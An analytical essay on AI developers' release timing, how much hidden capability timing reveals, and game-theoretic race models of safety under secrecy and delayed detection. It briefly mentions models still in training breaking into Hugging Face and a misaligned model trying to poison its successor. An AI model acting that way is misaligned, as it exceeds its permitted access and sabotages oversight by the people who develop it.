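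Companies sometimes agree on an announcement date. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI and Anthropic issue joint statement on cryptography weaknesses* (2026), the companies' researchers had found the weaknesses separately, and both companies had reported them to the US government, which referred to the discoveries on 2 December. Both companies therefore held their findings for at least three days before announcing them. An outsider who saw two announcements on the same date and didn't know about the agreement could easily have mistaken this for a race.

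### Launches brought forward

In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly said he would speed up launches because of a competitor. DeepSeek had released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January, and a week later it was causing alarm in the American industry. In a post that The Hill dates to the night of Monday 27 January, Altman called R1 impressive, promised much better models and added, "we will pull up some releases".

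A company can't bring a launch forward by much unless the model is nearly ready, so the post implies that OpenAI had something close to finished. However, it is hard to find a launch that moved. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* guessed that Altman meant o3, which OpenAI had already announced, but o3 came out 79 days after the post. The smaller o3-mini came out four days after the post, but it was already scheduled. Altman had written on 17 January that it would ship in about two weeks, and it shipped exactly two weeks later.

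Futurism also quotes Altman promising "some very cool stuff" on 20 January, before the alarm over R1 began. Deep Research, a tool that writes long reports from web sources, is the launch OpenAI is most likely to have moved, because it came out on a Sunday, 2 February, but nobody outside OpenAI knows the original date. Altman may have moved some launches by days or weeks, or he may have described the existing schedule in a way that made OpenAI look quick.

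GPT-5.2 raises the same problem. Google launched Gemini 3 to excellent reviews on 18 November 2025. At the start of December, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Nobody trains a new frontier model from scratch in 23 days, so OpenAI must have done most of the work before Gemini 3 appeared. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, told reporters that the model had been in preparation for months and that the code red was not the reason it came out that week.

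Simo had an obvious motive to deny a panic, but the denial is plausible. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.1 in November, so another model in December fitted its usual pace. OpenAI also could not have been holding GPT-5.2 for more than about three months, because its documentation gives 31 August 2025 as the end of the model's training data. The model was probably much younger than that at launch.

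### Research results posted within hours

Two research results from the autumn of 2026 are better evidence than product launches that a company had unreleased work ready. A research result is easier to time than a product because the company doesn't have to serve it to millions of customers, and a company that publishes after a rival loses most of the credit.

OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the worst-case time needed to solve a puzzle called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. In 3-SAT, a computer has to set true-or-false variables so that a set of short conditions all hold. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, notes that the announcement came with other results in mathematics and quantum physics, which suggests that OpenAI had planned the release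 for some time.

Anthropic posted its own refutation at 10:12 that evening, Pacific time. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) includes a statement that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, and that staff then worked with Claude on the presentation. The statement mentions OpenAI's result, so Anthropic finished writing the statement after hearing the news. A label on the page says that people understood only "some parts" of the paper. Anthropic may label all its AI-written mathematics this way, but the label would also fit a paper that Anthropic had meant to spend another week on.

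The result had no commercial use that might have justified waiting. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm does no better than trying every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory. Anthropic stood to gain credit from publishing that night.

Less than a month later, the order was reversed when both companies published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. VP ≠ VNP means, roughly, that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a large table of numbers, although a very similar quantity, the determinant, is easy to compute. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), Anthropic's proof appeared at 1:43 p.m. on 23 November and OpenAI's at 5:30 p.m., converted to Pacific time. OpenAI wrote in its update log that it had obtained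 the result on 6 November, 17 days earlier. It offered no evidence for that date and, having published second, had good reason to want an early one.

OpenAI's paper came with 440,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. If OpenAI had started only after seeing Anthropic's proof, its models would have had to write about 1,900 lines a minute for 3 hours and 47 minutes. A large team of AI agents might manage that, so the amount of code alone doesn't show that OpenAI started earlier.

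The content of the proof is more informative. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the lower bound on the number of operations needed as exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) for Anthropic and exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))) for OpenAI. Both grow faster than any polynomial, which is all the theorem requires, but Anthropic's grows faster, so it is the stronger result. A team that had started from Anthropic's paper would presumably have matched its bound.

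Aaronson thought on a first look that the techniques were similar, but *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the proofs differ at some key steps. OpenAI also claimed its bound for a broader kind of calculation, which only has to approximate the answer, but its Lean code covered only the exact kind. It would be odd to publish with that part unchecked if OpenAI had been free to choose when to publish. OpenAI probably already had a proof, was still checking part of it, and published when Anthropic did.

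The same reasoning will get weaker as AI research gets faster. Anthropic's model found the 3-SAT algorithm while writing about 14 million tokens. At 100 tokens a second, a single copy would need about 39 hours to write that many, but ten copies that could divide the work evenly would need only about four. A company that learned from a rival's announcement that a problem was solvable might soon solve it the same day. Anthropic's date of 16 October is probably right, but its posting on the same evening as OpenAI does not prove it.

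### How often chance would produce a match

Suppose a rival makes 20 launches a year, on random days. The chance that a company's own launch falls on the same day as at least one of them is:

1 − (364/365)^20 ≈ 5%

The chance that it falls within one day either side is:

1 − (362/365)^20 ≈ 15%

Companies rarely launch at weekends or on holidays. This leaves about 250 likely launch days a year, which raises the two figures to about 8% and 21%.

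Those are the odds for one launch. If the company also makes 20 launches a year, it should expect one or two accidental same-day matches with that rival each year. Three such companies form three pairs, so they should expect three to five matches a year in total. Journalists write about those days but not about the hundreds of days on which only one company launched something. Three years of launches should therefore produce a list of striking coincidences even if the companies ignored each other's calendars.

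When two companies launch on the same day, a gap of only minutes adds less evidence against coincidence than it seems to, because American AI companies tend to launch in the morning, Pacific time. If two of them both favour ten o'clock, they will tend to launch in the same hour whenever they happen to choose the same day.

Suppose a company holding a finished model would launch it on the same day as a rival half the time. A same-day launch is then about ten times as likely from that company as from one that picks its dates at random. If the company would instead launch within one day of its rival half the time, a launch that close is only about three times as likely from it as from a company picking at random. Even the higher ratio only helps distinguish holding a model back from picking dates at random. A company that had just finished its model and had heard about its rival's schedule might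 match the date just as often.

The two research results are unlikely to have coincided by chance, because the companies matched each other's theorems as well as dates. If each company had its proof ready and picked a random day in the next two weeks to publish, the second would have had about a 1 in 14 chance of picking the same day as the first, and about a 1 in 200 chance of doing so both times. It is much more likely that the second company published because the first had.

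The two companies also didn't need to coordinate secretly to solve the same problems in the same season. They had models of similar strength, worked on the same famous problems and read each other's papers. 新智元 found that Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP paper cites a manuscript by OpenAI. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) had already included progress in arithmetic circuit complexity, the problem's field.

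### Telling the explanations apart

The most useful check is whether customers could use the product on the day it was announced. A company can prepare a web page and demonstrations weeks in advance and publish them whenever it likes, so a well-timed announcement shows very little about whether the model was ready. To serve a model to paying customers, the company must have finished it and set aside chips to run it.

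Dates in a system card would be even better evidence. A developer whose last tests of the final version ended a month before launch was probably waiting for something, while one whose tests ended two days before probably wasn't. Developers tend to leave these dates out, as OpenAI did with the date staff began using GPT-6 Astra. Early testing by outsiders can sometimes provide similar evidence. For example, an anonymous version of GPT-4o appeared on Chatbot Arena several days before the launch, which showed that a strong version existed before anyone at OpenAI could have reacted to what Google showed at its conference.

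Faults at launch suggest that a company rushed, since it would have had time to fix them if it had held a finished model. But they are easy to misread. Wright describes poor early reviews of GPT-6.2, but users may dislike even a carefully prepared model. OpenAI also classed GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for its ability to improve AI, so improvising the whole launch in a few days would have broken the company's own safety rules.

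Sora fails almost all of these checks. Gemini 1.5 came out a few hours before Sora on the same day, according to Interconnects' *OpenAI's Sora for video, Gemini 1.5's infinite context*. Robison's (2024) report on Sora, *OpenAI just shifted the generative AI battle to Hollywood*, was online by 4:28 p.m. Eastern time. OpenAI must have made its sample videos before that day, so it had a model that outsiders knew nothing about. But the public could not use it, according to Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI's New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora*.

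When OpenAI announced Sora in February, it had a research model and some impressive videos. Outside safety testing was only beginning, and the company admitted that the model had trouble with simple physics. OpenAI opened Sora to the public on 9 December, 298 days later, and by then it was offering a newer and faster version. Nobody has shown that OpenAI chose the announcement date in response to Google. If it did, its response was to publish videos, which it could have done on almost any day that month.

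GPT-5.3-Codex is a much better example. Paying customers could use it on 5 February 2026, so OpenAI had finished the model and wasn't merely announcing it. According to Deep News' *AI Programming Battle Ignites as OpenAI and Anthropic Simultaneously Launch New Models*, Altman wrote that the company had used the model to help build itself. Its staff had therefore been using some version of it for a while, which makes a last-minute scramble unlikely.

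Deep News presents the launch as timed to coincide precisely with Anthropic's but gives no evidence of when OpenAI could first have launched, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was holding the model back. Staff use doesn't show this either, because it is a normal step before release and would have happened even if the model had gone on sale as soon as it was ready. Anthropic's reported 15-minute change is equally weak evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was held back, since any company due to launch at ten has everything in place by a quarter to. Most likely, both companies had planned a launch for about that week and at least one of them knew when the other would launch.

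### How much hidden capability timing can show

When the delay before release can be estimated, it is usually a matter of weeks. Anthropic dates its 3-SAT algorithm to 10 days before publication, and OpenAI dates its VP ≠ VNP result to 17 days before. GPT-5.2 could have waited longer, but at most about three months.

A developer that holds a finished model for a few weeks hides only a small gain in capability. If scores on Epoch AI's index rise by 2 points a month, a three-week delay hides about 1.4 points, far less than the 8 points by which Claude Mythos Preview led Anthropic's public models.

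Research results can reveal an older gap if the developer says which model produced them. For example, OpenAI credited its disproof of a geometry conjecture to an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, from 6 October, likewise attributes its results to an internal frontier model and links to the company's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. In both cases, outsiders learned about the model's age from the attribution and could not have learned it from the publication date.

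Launch timing reveals the least about models still in training, which matter most to a rival. Even the exact times of the launches on 5 February 2026 showed only that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a product ready to sell. Anthropic was almost certainly training Mythos Preview that morning, and its staff started using an early version 19 days later.

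## When not knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer or more dangerous

A company that cannot tell how strong its rival is might cut safety work in case the rival is close, or keep it up because cutting it might well gain it nothing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model to find out which effect is larger, and surprisingly found that a race can become more dangerous as competitors learn more about each other. This result follows from the model's assumptions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, later added luck to the model and concluded that openness about capability is often safer than secrecy, but their conclusion depends on a formula that appears to be wrong.

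### How the model works

Each competitor has a capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is x − s. In the 2013 version, the competitor with the best performance always wins. The winner then deploys its AI, and s is the chance that this goes well. If it goes badly, every competitor loses everything in the disaster.

Giving up all safety therefore adds one unit of performance. If a company could save a month by dropping all its safety work, a capability advantage of 2 would equal a two-month head start.

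A competitor gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η (eta) measures enmity. At η = 0 the competitor doesn't care who wins, and at η = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The latter might fit a state that expects to be conquered if it loses, but it seems too extreme for a company that would still have customers if it came second.

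Each competitor's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), with every value equally likely, and everyone knows this range. The model compares three cases: private information, which is roughly the position of AI developers with unreleased models; public information; and no information, in which competitors don't even know their own capability. The solution in each case is a Nash equilibrium, in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own safety level.

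### A worked example

Take two companies with η = 1 and capabilities between 0 and 4.

With no information, both companies choose full safety. Suppose one of them cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9. Its chance of winning rises by about 0.1/4, or 2.5 percentage points, which raises its expected payoff by about 0.025. But it would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins is now 10 percentage points more likely to end in disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.05. The loss is larger than the gain, so neither company cuts safety and the risk of disaster is 0.

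With private information, a company's best choice depends on its own capability. Suppose its rival always performs at half its capability. A company that performs at k then beats every rival whose capability is below 2k, which has a probability of 2k/4. If it wins, its safety is x − k, so its expected payoff is (x − k) × 2k/4. This is largest at k = x/2, which leaves x/2 for safety. Halving is thus the best response to a rival that also halves. Safety can't exceed 1, so the full rule is:

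private-information safety = min(1, x/2)

Only companies with a capability below 2 cut corners. The stronger company wins, and a disaster is possible only if it too is below 2. The probability density of the higher capability is x/8, so:

risk = ∫₀² (1 − x/2)(x/8) dx = 1/12 ≈ 8%

A simpler calculation gives the same answer. Both companies are below 2 in a quarter of races, and the winner's safety in those races averages two-thirds, so the risk is one-third in those races and one-twelfth overall.

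With public information, the size of the lead determines safety. If the leader's safety is s and its lead is Δ (delta), the follower can overtake it only by reducing its own safety below s − Δ. At η = 1 the follower gets nothing from losing, so it will overtake as long as that leaves it any safety at all. The leader prevents this by keeping its own safety no higher than its lead:

public-information safety = min(1, Δ)

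The density of the lead is (4 − Δ)/8, which gives:

risk = ∫₀¹ (1 − Δ)(4 − Δ)/8 dΔ = 11/48 ≈ 23%

The lead is below 1 in 44% of races, and those races end in disaster about half the time.

Making capabilities public makes some races more dangerous and others safer. If the capabilities are 3.0 and 2.8, a leader that doesn't know its rival's capability chooses full safety, because it thinks it is probably well ahead. When both capabilities become public, it sees that its lead is only 0.2 and cuts its safety to 20%. If the capabilities are 1.5 and 0.2, a leader that doesn't know its rival's capability fears that it is behind and chooses 75% safety. When both become public, it sees that it leads by 1.3 and chooses full safety.

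Disclosure may lead rivals to relax if they discover that they are far apart, or to cut safety if they discover that they are close. In this example, the second effect does more damage, partly because close races are more common than races between two weak companies.

The gap widens as the range of capabilities grows. A dangerous race under private information requires both companies to be weak, and the probability of that falls with the square of the range. Under public information it only requires them to be close, which becomes less likely roughly in proportion to the range. Doubling the range from 4 to 8 cuts the risk to about a quarter in one case and a half in the other. Extra competitors add risk in all three cases when the range is 4:

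| Disaster risk at η = 1 | Two companies, range 0–4 | Two companies, range 0–8 | Five companies, range 0–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Private information | 8% | 2% | 33% |
| Public information | 23% | 12% | 45% |

If the range of possible capabilities is narrow, secrecy does not reduce the risk. At η = 1 and a range of 0 to 1, the risk is 67% whether capabilities are private or public, because two companies that already know they are nearly level learn little from each other's test scores. The same is true of two very advanced companies, since only the width of the range matters here. In this model, unreleased systems make the race safer only if they leave real doubt about whether it is close.

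### Lower enmity can reverse the order

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race can be safer when competitors know each other's capabilities (public information) than when each knows only its own (private information), if enmity (η) and the range of possible capabilities are both low. With two competitors, the leader's safety level is x/(1 + η) under private information, where x is its capability, and Δ/η under public information, where Δ is its lead over its rival. Both have a maximum of 1. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles safety under public information, up to that maximum, but raises it by only a third under private information. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and η = 0.5, the disaster risk is about 56% under private information and 42% under public information.

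The public rule comes from the follower's choice between overtaking, which would give it slightly less than s − Δ, and losing, which gives it (1 − η)s. It stops competing when these are equal, at s = Δ/η. A follower that doesn't much mind losing gives up sooner, so the leader can be more careful.

The point at which the order changes can be calculated. When μ is at least η + 1, the risks for two competitors are:

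private risk = (η + 1)² / (3μ²)

public risk = η/μ − η²/(3μ²)

Public information is therefore riskier when:

μ > [(η + 1)² + η²] / (3η)

Emery-Xu and colleagues print this condition with (η + 1) cubed in both the preprint and the journal article, but it should be squared. At η = 0.5 and μ = 2, for example, the risk is 19% with private information and 23% with public information, so public information is riskier. Squaring gives a threshold of 1.67, which is consistent with this result, whereas cubing gives 2.42, which would wrongly make private information riskier.

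Even the corrected condition applies only when μ is at least η + 1. At η = 1, it gives a threshold of μ = 1.67, but it isn't valid for μ below 2. When η = 1, the two risks are exactly equal for any μ up to 1, and public information is riskier for any μ above 1.

Competitors could also lower enmity by agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to this model under which the winner gives part of its prize to chosen causes. If companies value those causes as much as their own profits, pledging half the prize has the same effect on safety as halving enmity. In the worked example, this would cut the risk from 23% to 12% under public information and from 8% to 5% under private information. The pledge would reduce risk much less if companies cared little about the causes.

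### When luck can decide the race

In the 2013 model, the tiniest advantage guarantees victory. That is a strong assumption for research, where a weaker team may stumble on the right idea first. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace it with a probability. If k is each side's performance, then:

probability that i wins = exp(m kᵢ) / [exp(m kᵢ) + exp(m kⱼ)]

The number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a performance lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning at m = 1, 88% at m = 4 and more than 99% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

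*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft, applies this to AI. Decisiveness is high if known methods will produce very advanced AI once someone runs them on enough chips, because the company with the most chips will probably win. It is low if researchers don't yet know which algorithms will work. The present race has elements of both. Computing power clearly matters, but Anthropic attributed Claude Mythos Preview's jump in capability to human research, and rivals could not have predicted that jump by counting Anthropic's chips.

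Lower decisiveness generally makes the race safer because cutting corners does less to improve a rival's chance of winning. Under public information, two equally capable rivals choose safety of 2/(mη), up to a maximum of 1. At η = 0.9, safety is 22% when m is 10 and 56% when m is 4.

The draft's main comparison uses μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9. (The text gives η as 0.2 at one point, but this must be a slip, because even equal rivals would choose full safety at that value.) At m = 7, the calculated risk is 45% under private information and 47% under public information. At m = 4, it is 36% under private information and 31% under public information. In the published article, the order switches at about m = 6.

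The article's explanation is that public information is dangerous mainly when rivals are close, and close rivals respond strongly to luck. As m falls, the leader's chance of winning drops quickly, and both sides see that cutting corners gains them less and become more careful. Under private information, a weak competitor never learns how the race stands, so it keeps taking risks in case its rival is also weak, and safety improves more slowly.

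This explanation is reasonable, but the private-information formula behind it gives the wrong result when the range of capabilities shrinks almost to nothing. Everyone then knows that all competitors are equal, so it cannot matter whether capabilities are officially private or public. At η = 1, the article's formulas for no information and public information both correctly give safety of 2/m, but its private-information formula gives only about 1.39/m. At m = 4, that is 35% safety instead of 50%.

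The cause seems to be that the private formula adds luck to the rival's capability before the rival chooses its level of safety, while the public formula adds it afterward. The private formula therefore treats the rival as if it knew in advance how lucky it would be, which overstates the risk whenever luck matters. A fully decisive race involves no luck, so the 2013 results still hold in that case.

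The correction changes the conclusion. With μ = 1.44, η = 1 and m = 4, solving the private case numerically from the stated win probability gives a disaster risk of about 29%, compared with about 38% in the public case. Contrary to the article, private information is still safer than public information at this level of decisiveness.

One corrected case doesn't show that a reversal never happens, and lower enmity can produce one. But the claim that lower decisiveness alone makes openness safer isn't well supported. This matters for policy because Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend that capabilities be public knowledge early in research, when decisiveness is probably low.

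Luck can also keep one rival from relaxing when both find they are far apart. At η = 1 and m = 4, a leader that is known to be ahead by about 1.2 chooses full safety and wins 88% of the time. Its follower chooses only 28% safety, because it has nothing to lose, and wins the other 12%. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, likewise finds that hostility matters, since a follower waits to deploy until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately adversarial or if it is not very capable. In a bitter rivalry, revealing a large lead may therefore make the leader more cautious but not the follower.

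### How well the model fits AI developers

The model helps show which conditions make secrecy protective, but these percentages don't forecast the risk from real AI. Nobody has measured η, m or μ for the companies involved, and a small change in any of them can alter the result. Several of the model's assumptions also clearly fail for AI developers.

In the 2013 model, competitors choose their level of safety once, at the same time, and never revise it, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) classifies the model as static. AI developers revise their plans constantly, which makes pacing possible, but a static model cannot represent pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, so allowing for repeated choices favours openness.

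Rivals who can see each other can also become more reckless when they choose repeatedly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 participants could see each other's moves, and the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Participants were also more likely to switch to safety after their opponent chose safely. The experiment found some evidence that leaders relax, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The experiment tests the model only loosely, because an unsafe choice endangered only the participant who made it, while a disaster in the model harms everyone.

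The model also assumes that everyone knows the true range of capabilities and reasons correctly from it. Real rivals have to guess the range. If they guess too high, they may cut back on safety to catch up with a competitor that is less capable than they think, which would make secrecy more dangerous than it is in the model.

Developers can also be unsure of their own strength. This moves the race from the private case towards the no-information case, the safest of the three. The effect is probably small, because a developer that can test its own models knows far more than competitors in the no-information case do.

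Competitors in the model cannot spy, leak or choose what to publish. In an AI race, spying and leaks make private information partly public. The model implies that this adds risk when the companies are closely matched and hostile. Selective publication is harder to analyse because it changes a rival's beliefs without making them accurate. Emery-Xu and colleagues say later models should include voluntary disclosure and spying.

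Before competitors in the 2013 model know their own capabilities, they would all prefer the information rules that make disaster least likely, because their average payoff is proportional to average safety. They could disagree once they know their capabilities. In the worked example, a strong company with a capability of 2 expects a payoff of 0.5 if capabilities stay private and 0.375 if both become public. A weak company with a capability of 1 expects 0.125 either way. Secrecy is also safer in that example, so the strong company's interest matches everyone else's, but it might not in a race where openness would be safer.

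The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues treats capability as fixed before the race begins, on the grounds that such races are usually too short for states to increase their budgets much. This assumption fits AI developers badly, since they can buy more chips and use their internal models to speed up research. A worried company can respond to uncertainty by spending more instead of cutting safety, which makes secrecy less dangerous in the short run. But if its extra spending frightens the rival into doing the same, both may reach dangerous capabilities sooner. An internal model that accelerates research could also widen the range of possible leads over time. In the Emery-Xu model, a wider range lowers the risk, and lowers it fastest under private information.

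The assumed trade-off between safety and performance may also be wrong. In the race model, each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit, and competitors know exactly how much protection it provides. In practice, some safety work reduces performance only slightly, and some improves the product, because customers want an AI that follows instructions. If full safety reduced performance by half as much, the range of capabilities would be twice as wide relative to that reduction. This is the change from 4 to 8 in the table, which lowers the risk in both cases. Uncertainty about whether safety measures work raises the risk if it makes a cautious company less willing to give up performance for them.

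Finally, in the basic model only the winner can cause a disaster. But AI companies can cause serious harm without winning. For example, models that OpenAI was still training broke into Hugging Face. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore consider races in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety. Each side then benefits less from its own caution and is tempted to rely on the other's. With no information, η = 1, a range of 0 to 2 and a fully decisive race, the risk is 0 if only the winner's safety counts and 50% if both sides' safety counts equally.

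This change probably weakens the case for openness between bitter rivals. At η = 1, a company that knows it has lost gets 0 whether its rival succeeds or there is a disaster, so it gains nothing from being careful. If it doesn't know this, it still takes some care in case it wins.

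## When a rival's speeding up is discovered late

If companies can change speed at any time, each can develop slowly until the other speeds up, then speed up too. That threat works only if a company discovers its rival's speeding up before the rival has benefited from it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh calculate how long a company can hide its progress before this cooperation breaks down.

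### A race with a choice of speed

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full racing). A firm's capability is the total distance it has covered. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is below 1 and outside the firms' control. There is no danger until the more advanced firm overtakes safety research. After that, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing therefore means moving at speed g, level with safety research.

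Until a disaster, a firm earns profit at this rate:

profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α (alpha), and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate, β (beta). Both firms therefore earn more if they advance together. They discount future profit at rate r. For two firms that start level with safety, pacing forever is worth this multiple of current profit:

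P(0) = 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

A firm sees its own progress immediately but sees its rival's only when the rival deploys a model, L time units after developing it. Suppose both firms have been pacing and the first secretly starts racing at time 0. The second finds out at time L, when the first deploys its first faster model. The second then races too, but can't deploy its faster models until 2L. By the time both are racing, the first firm has a lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps for as long as it stays at full speed.

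Cheating is worth:

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)) ds

The first integral is what the cheater earns while its rival's products are still improving slowly. The second is what it earns afterwards with its lasting lead. Λ(s) is the disaster risk that has built up after s time units at full speed. B(L) and P(0) both leave out profit before time L because neither firm can change it by then. Cheating pays if B(L) is greater than P(0).

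If the risk is a constant λ (lambda) whenever capability is ahead of safety, there are three possibilities:

| Disaster risk, λ | Can pacing last? |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | No, however short the lag |
| Between that and (1 − g)α | Only if the lag is no longer than L*, where B(L*) = P(0) |
| (1 − g)α or more | Yes, however long the lag |

When risk rises as capability pulls further ahead, Fudenberg and Koh compare the lower limit with the constant risk that would make racing equally valuable. Their result does not cover a race that starts out only moderately dangerous but eventually becomes riskier than (1 − g)α, and AI may well be such a race.

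### How long is too long

Take g = 0.5, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and r = 0.15. Pacing is then worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10. While its rival is still pacing, the cheater's profit grows exactly as fast as the firm discounts it, so only the chance of disaster reduces its value. The cheating formula becomes:

B(L) = (1 − e^(−λL))/λ + e^(−λL)/(λ + 0.05)

At λ = 0.07, write q for e^(−0.07L), the chance of getting through L time units of risk without a disaster. Cheating is worth the same as pacing when:

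(1 − q)/0.07 + q/0.12 = 10

This gives q = 0.72, so L = −ln(0.72)/0.07, or about 4.7 time units. At that lag, the cheater earns 4 before its rival's response takes effect and 6 afterwards. With a lag of 2, cheating would be worth 9.1, so both firms would keep pacing. With a lag of 8, it would be worth 10.9, and pacing would collapse.

| Disaster risk, λ | Value of racing if the rival responds at once | Value of racing if the rival never finds out | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
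|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 11.1 | 25.0 | None |
| 0.06 | 9.1 | 16.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.07 | 8.3 | 14.3 | 4.7 |
| 0.09 | 7.1 | 11.1 | 14 |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 10.0 | Any |

The lag in discovering that a rival has sped up matters only when the risk is between 0.05 and 0.10. Below 0.05, racing is better than pacing even if the rival responds instantly, so more openness can't help. From 0.10 upwards, cheating isn't worthwhile even if nobody ever discovers it, because the cheater is too likely to destroy its own business.

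Firms can therefore tolerate more secrecy when they believe the technology is more dangerous. The model assumes they agree about the danger, but disagreement can prevent them from pacing. Suppose one firm thinks the risk is 0.07 and the other thinks it is 0.04. The first would pace if it could check on its rival often enough. The second would race anyway because, at its own estimate of the risk, racing is worth 11.1 even if its rival catches it immediately.

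A short lag also makes pacing possible but not certain. Both firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag, even when the risk is high. If a firm expects its rival to race regardless, slowing down lowers its profit without reducing the risk, which depends only on the more advanced firm. The firms still need some way to move together from racing to pacing.

Faster safety research can make up for poor visibility. If safety advanced at 0.7 instead of 0.5, the two limits would fall from 0.05 and 0.10 to 0.03 and 0.06, so pacing at a risk of 0.07 would hold however long the lag. If safety advanced at less than 0.3, pacing at that risk would fail at any lag.

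These numbers are not estimates for real companies, and the time unit is arbitrary. If the unit is a year, the longest tolerable lag of 4.7 is far longer than any documented delay before release. If it is a month, the limit is shorter than the seven months between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, but firms would also have to discount next month's profit by about 14%, which seems extreme. It is more useful to know how the limit scales. If profits, risk and discounting all run four times as fast, the longest tolerable lag is a quarter as long.

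### If internal models matter before release

This model assumes that a capability creates neither profit nor risk until the firm deploys it. Both parts of the assumption are doubtful. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst loss-of-control risks may arise during internal deployment, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might try to poison its successor. Companies can also benefit from using models internally well before they sell them.

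Changing the timing in the worked example, with λ = 0.07, gives these results:

| When progress affects profit | When progress creates risk | Longest lag at which racing forever doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| On deployment | On deployment | 4.7 |
| Immediately | Immediately | 4.7 |
| On deployment | Immediately | Any |
| Immediately | On deployment | 1.7 |

If a cheating company's internal models bring both benefits and danger immediately, the limit doesn't change, because both come earlier by the same amount. If the danger comes first, cheating becomes unattractive at any lag, since the company may be ruined before it earns anything from its faster models. The worst case for pacing is a company that benefits from its internal models immediately but faces the danger only after release.

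Real developers are probably closest to the second row, so the assumption distorts the incentive to cheat less than it might seem. It distorts the definition of what counts as safe more. In the model, firms that are pacing keep their deployed capability level with safety, so their internal capability exceeds safety by gL, or about 2.3 units at a lag of 4.7. If internal models are dangerous, two firms that both appear to be pacing are already taking a risk, and they would need to hold their internal models to the safe level instead.

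A fixed lag is also unrealistic, because a company can choose when to release. It could sell models that improve at the agreed pace while its internal models improve faster, and its rival would have nothing to react to. The cheater would lose sales by holding back its better models, so it would eventually release them. But the limit should be compared with the longest lag a cheater would choose, which may be much longer than the industry's usual delay.

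An unpredictable lag is less of a problem than a fixed one. If the rival's chance of finding out were the same in every time unit, racing at λ = 0.07 would benefit the cheater only if discovery took more than 5.6 time units on average, compared with 4.7 for a fixed lag. The cheater may stay hidden for longer than average, but it may not survive long enough to benefit from much of the extra time. It therefore loses more when discovery comes early than it gains when discovery comes late by the same amount.

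The speed limit of 1 may be the assumption that matters most for AI, because it rules out a company using its hidden models to do research faster and so build better hidden models. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for similarly overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

Suppose a cheater's hidden models double its speed after two time units. When the rival finds out at time 4.7, the cheater's lead will be about 5 units instead of 2.3. If the rival can then go only at speed 1, it will keep falling further behind, so its threat to race will be a much weaker deterrent. The larger lead and the weaker threat both make pacing harder to sustain. However, if risk rises with the gap between capability and safety, the cheater also reaches dangerous levels of risk sooner, which would deter a company from cheating only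 if it recognises the danger.

The model also assumes that the rival measures capability perfectly, though with a delay. Under the strategy that sustains pacing, the rival races forever after it sees any departure from the agreed path. Real capability scores have error ranges of several points, so a company that followed this rule could start a race over a measurement error. A rule that tolerated small departures would avoid that, but a rival could exploit it by going slightly faster than agreed.

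### When a rival's restraint is discovered late

A firm can also be slow to learn that its rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each advance at full speed until they choose to stop permanently. The risk comes from advancing the technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped, and each keeps earning from what it has built. If the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop as long as the other does too.

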